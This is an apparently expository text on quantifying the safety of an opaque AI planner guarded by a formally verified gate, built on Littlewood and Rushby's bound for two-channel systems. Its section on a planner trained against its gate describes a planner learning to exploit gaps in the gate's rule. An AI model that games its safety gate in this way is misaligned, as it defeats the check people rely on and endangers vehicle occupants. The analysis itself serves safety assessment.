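SAGE assumes that each step in a plan will have its intended effect, so a plan to find a mug and pick it up can pass even if there is no mug in the house. In harder tasks with one model, 94% of steps met their preconditions, although 53% named an object that was not in view. Some of those objects may have been inside cupboards, but Bui and colleagues confirm that the plans sometimes refer to absent objects.

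Engineers can reduce the risk of stale facts by requiring a fresh look-up immediately before each irreversible step. A safer approach is to have the tool check the condition as part of the action. For example, an airline's database could refuse a cancellation if the booking is more than 24 hours old and no exception applies. This leaves no gap between the check and the action, and it protects the reservation from every planner that uses the tool.

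## Can the evidence be combined into one figure for the whole system?

An assessor may have a failure rate for the planner from tests, a proof about the gate and an estimate of how often the sensors fail. To compare the vehicle with a safety target, she must combine these into one rate of dangerous failures. The obvious method is to multiply. If the planner proposes a dangerous plan once in 100,000 hours and the gate misses one dangerous plan in 1,000, the vehicle would seem to fail once in 100 million hours.

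Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives the wrong figure if the situations that defeat the planner also tend to defeat the gate. For two fallible components, Littlewood and Rushby give the probability of joint failure as the product of the two failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both. In the earlier example of separately written programs, the product was 1 in a million and the covariance was 99 in a million. Engineers seldom know the covariance.

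Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance if one channel is so simple that it may have no faults at all.

### Two ways to shut down a reactor

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which one of the authors helped to assess in the early 1990s. Either of two systems can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the assessors relied on a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 demands.

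The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults, but a regulator would want to allow for the chance that they are wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail dangerously, however long it ran. To interpret the probability of imperfection, *P*, they imagine all the programs that developers might have written for the same problem with the same methods. *P* is the probability that a program drawn from this collection contains a dangerous fault.

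Suppose the primary system fails on a fraction *p* of demands. The probability that both systems fail on a random demand is then at most p × P, for three reasons:

1. A perfect secondary system never fails, so both can fail only if the primary fails and the secondary is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect secondary would fail, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that it fails whenever the primary does.
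3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the secondary's design and is the same on every demand. If *p* is known, learning that the secondary is imperfect says nothing about whether the next demand will defeat the primary. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

The third step doesn't work for two failure probabilities, because a demand that makes the secondary fail is more likely to be hard for the primary too.

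### The bound for a planner and its gate

A planner works continuously, so its failures have a rate per hour, *F*. In a very short time *t*, it proposes a dangerous plan with probability F × t. By the same three steps, the probability that it proposes a dangerous plan and the gate passes it is at most F × t × P. Dividing by *t* gives a rate of at most F × P.

The planner and the gate may also share mechanisms, such as a distance sensor, whose failure defeats both. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate rate, *M*, for these failures and exclude them from *F* and *P*:

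dangerous failure rate ≤ M + F × P

Suppose *F* is 10⁻⁵ per hour, *P* is 10⁻³ and *M* is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 9 million hours. The gate reduces the planner's failure rate by a factor of about 90. The table shows the effect of improving each part.

| Improvement | M | F × P | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
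| *P* ten times smaller | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *M* ten times smaller | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Making the proof ten times better lowers the total failure rate by only 8%, while making shared failures ten times rarer lowers it by 82%. Even a perfect gate would leave a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby expect that good design can make *M* small, for example by giving the gate its own sensors.

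The product F × P is an average over the assessor's beliefs about the gate. The assessor gives a probability of 0.999 that the gate is perfect, in which case this term is zero, and 0.001 that it has a fault, in which case it may let through every dangerous plan, at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Every vehicle with the same gate would share the fault, so no fleet would show F × P as a frequency.

The bound leaves out two other risks. Littlewood and Rushby assess *P* against the property that the gate checks, so a gate can be perfect even if its rule suits real conditions as badly as the one on Flight 903. If a vehicle with the braking gate swerved into another car once in a million hours, that would add 10⁻⁶ per hour, about nine times the total above. Littlewood and Rushby also leave recovery after an alarm to future work. If the fallback failed on one in 1,000 rejected plans, it would add about 10⁻⁸ per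 hour, as much as the gate does.

### The matching bound for false alarms

A gate can also stop the vehicle for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of these false alarms in the same way:

false alarm rate ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

M₂ is the rate of false alarms caused by shared mechanisms. P₂ is the probability that the gate has any fault that could cause a false alarm, and F₂ is the rate at which the gate would raise false alarms if it had such a fault. Unlike *F*, F₂ describes the gate and not the planner.

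If a false alarm does serious harm, P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. However, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that representative tests of the gate could support an F₂ of about 10⁻³, and P₂ could then be about 10⁻³ too. Multiplying the two would give a rate of 10⁻⁶ false alarms per hour.

Multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by its cost and adding the results gives the total risk. Suppose M₂ is also 10⁻⁶, so the false alarm rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If a dangerous failure is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, dangerous failures account for about 85% of the total risk. If it is only ten times as costly, false alarms account for most of the risk.

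This bound covers only faults in the gate. When the braking gate rejects a plan because its rule ignores the possibility of steering, it is working as specified, so engineers have to count those rejections separately. The number of such rejections depends on the planner.

### What an opaque planner does to each term

Engineers can estimate *F*, the rate of dangerous plans, for an opaque planner only by testing it. Showing with 95% confidence that *F* is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous plan, and retraining the planner restarts the count.

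An assessor who makes no claim about *F* must rely on *P* alone. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) points out that the probability that a program fails can't exceed the probability that it is imperfect, since a perfect program never fails. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) notes that this holds for any period of operation. If *P* is 10⁻³, the gate has at least a 99.9% chance of never wrongly admitting a dangerous plan, in any vehicle, with any planner that the assessment covers.

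This guarantee does not weaken over time, but it cannot show that failures would be rare if the gate had a fault. If a planner proposed one dangerous plan an hour, F × P would be 10⁻³ per hour, about 9,000 times the total in the earlier example.

An opaque planner can also raise *M*. Suppose an end-to-end network supplies the gate's distances as well as the plans, and half of the 10⁻⁵ dangerous plans per hour result from misjudged distances. The gate relies on the same distances, so it misses these plans, and *M* is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. The gate can then at most halve the vehicle's failure rate, however good its proof is.

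*P* depends on the planner, because Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. The gate that overflows at 50 m/s is perfect behind a planner that never exceeds 40 m/s and imperfect behind one that reaches 50 m/s. To keep the same *P* after retraining, an assessor has to consider every input that any permitted planner could produce. Unlike a record of past driving, a proof can cover all of these inputs.

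### A planner trained against its gate

The independence step is less secure if developers train the planner against the gate. Littlewood and Rushby leave adaptive control to future work, so what follows is an inference from their proof, not a published result.

A planner rewarded for getting plans past its gate may learn to exploit a gap in the gate's rule, whereas the primary system at Sizewell B was not designed to exploit faults in the secondary. If the planner does learn this, the gate's imperfection would affect how often it proposes dangerous plans, contrary to the third step.

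The bound still holds if training only moves dangerous plans into the gap, because it already assumes that an imperfect gate misses all of them. It can fail if training makes dangerous plans more frequent. Suppose training produces a planner with a dangerous-plan rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour if the gate is perfect, but 10⁻³ per hour if the gate has a gap. If the probability of a gap, *P*, is 10⁻³, the average dangerous-plan rate, *F*, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so *F* × *P* is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the gate lets dangerous plans through only if it has a gap, and the planner's rate is then 10⁻³ per hour, so the correct product is 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 90 times higher.

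The assessor needs the planner's failure rate if the gate is imperfect. Testing the finished planner can help, because the tests reflect whatever it learned from the gate. If it drove for 300,000 hours without a dangerous plan, a rate of 10⁻³ per hour would be practically impossible, since it would have produced about 300 of them. But the testers have to recognize dangerous plans without relying on the gate. Counting the gate's rejections would take less work, but would miss the dangerous plans it accepts.

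### How an assessor might justify P

Rushby lists what could be wrong with a formally verified program and suggests how much probability to assign to each problem:

| Problem | Suggested probability | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement does not mean what its authors intended | About 10⁻⁴ | Prove consequences that should follow, and check that false claims fail |
| The verification leaves gaps, such as unverified translation into code | About 10⁻⁴ | Generate tests from the specification and run them on the real computer |
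| The proof tool accepts a false proof | 10⁻⁵ or less | Use a small or verified proof checker, or several different ones |

He leaves wrong safety requirements out of this list because they would undermine the safety case for the whole system. The three figures add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, about twice his target of 10⁻⁴, though he intends the figures only as orders of magnitude.

The ranking comes from Rushby's experience of verification, and it fits the evidence from verified software, where faults in specifications and connecting code outnumbered faults in proof tools. The figures have much less support. In the AWS library, researchers found six faults in the specifications and supporting code for 169 proofs. Most of these did not hide a fault in the program, so they can't be used to calculate *P*, but they suggest that a one-in-10,000 chance of a wrong formal statement is optimistic for a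 typical proof.

Measuring *P* directly would require many gates built by the same process. Zhao and colleagues mention a rough example from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 programs never failed in testing. If all six were perfect, *P* for that process would be about 78%. The programmers did not use formal proofs, so *P* should be much lower for a verified gate. But to show with 95% confidence that *P* is below 10⁻³, engineers would have to build about 3,000 gates independently and find no dangerous fault in any of them.

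*P* is therefore a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience in assessing it and that they had little idea what values assessors would choose. They use 10⁻² in their main example, although they consider values down to 10⁻⁴ credible. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating records of earlier, similar systems to inform the judgement, but the assessor would still have to decide how similar the systems are.

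Rushby argues that certifiers already make such judgements implicitly. The extra objectives for level A aviation software, such as MC/DC testing, make more sense as evidence that no dangerous fault remains than as support for a failure rate.

### Channels that are almost perfect

Running a gate for a long time without a failure may not reduce *P* much, because a gate that fails once in a trillion demands would pass the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues report that if an assessor specifies only a few features of her prior beliefs, then in the worst case even infinitely many successful tests do not increase her confidence that the gate is perfect.

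They therefore define a channel as quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on a demand is below a small number ε, chosen so that a failure during the system's life is unlikely. For example, a reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years. If ε is 10⁻⁴, it has about a 99% chance of handling them all.

If *P* now means the probability that the second channel is not quasi-perfect, the two channels fail together on a demand with probability at most

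ε × (1 − P) + p × P

The first term is not multiplied by *p*, because a quasi-perfect channel's rare failures might all occur on demands that defeat the other channel.

Tests can reduce this *P*, but only if there are enough tests to detect failure rates near ε. In an illustrative calculation with ε at one in a million, Zhao and colleagues start with an upper limit of 78% on *P*. After 100,000 successful tests, the limit is still 74%. After 10 million, it is 0.014%, because a channel that fails once in a million demands has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all. At the rate Ashmore achieved, a single processor core could run 10 million tests of a small gate in about nine hours.

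A gate might be quasi-perfect with one planner because the inputs it mishandles almost never occur, and then fail often with another. A gate that is perfect over all permitted inputs stays perfect when the planner changes, but engineers would have to retest a quasi-perfect gate after retraining the planner.

### When doubts about both channels go together

The proof of the product bound assumes that *p* and *P* are known. In practice, an assessor is unsure of both, and her doubts may be linked. If the primary system fails in a test, she may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make her less confident in the secondary system.

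For the reactor, Littlewood and Rushby represent all such links by a probability *C* that a common cause makes both channels fail. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, the lowest figure that UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. With *p* at 10⁻³ and *P* at 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from *C*. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, an independent summary, uses 10⁻³ for both *p* and *P* and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from *C*. For a planner and its gate, Littlewood and Rushby think the two jobs differ enough that *M* can replace *C*. This replacement is less convincing if the planner has been trained against the gate.

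Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, calculate what an assessor can claim without assuming that her doubts about *p* and *P* are independent. Suppose she is 95% confident that *p* is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *P* is below 10⁻². In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both claims are wrong, and *p* and *P* are then both 1. Her probability of system failure could therefore be as high as about 5%, far above the 10⁻⁷ she would get by multiplying the two bounds.

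Firm upper limits help a lot. If she is also certain that *p* is at most 10⁻³ and *P* at most 10⁻¹, their formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The paper prints 10⁻⁵ because one term in the sum is a hundred times too large. Zhao and colleagues' later version of the example gives 5.2 × 10⁻⁶.

She can also multiply the claims and add the doubts. The product is below 10⁻⁷ unless at least one claim is wrong, and the probability of that is at most 10%. She can therefore be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷, but this puts no limit on how high it might be in the other 10% of cases.

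In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) criticizes the assumptions behind the product bound. They imply that the simple channel either never fails or fails at least as often as the complex one, which he doubts any assessor would find plausible. He also proves that beliefs about the two channels that are independent before testing may become dependent afterwards, even if no test fails.

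The worst-case assumption can also become far too optimistic when an assessor uses it to interpret test results. Suppose the gate stops a dangerous plan. Under the assumption, an imperfect gate would have missed the plan, so this single success would prove that the gate is perfect. But a faulty gate can still stop many dangerous plans. An assessor can use the assumption to calculate a bound from an existing value of *P*, but should not use it to update *P* after the gate stops a plan.

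If a fault in the gate causes it to fail even once, the gate is certainly imperfect and *P* becomes 1. The bound then rises to M + F, which includes no reduction in risk from the gate.
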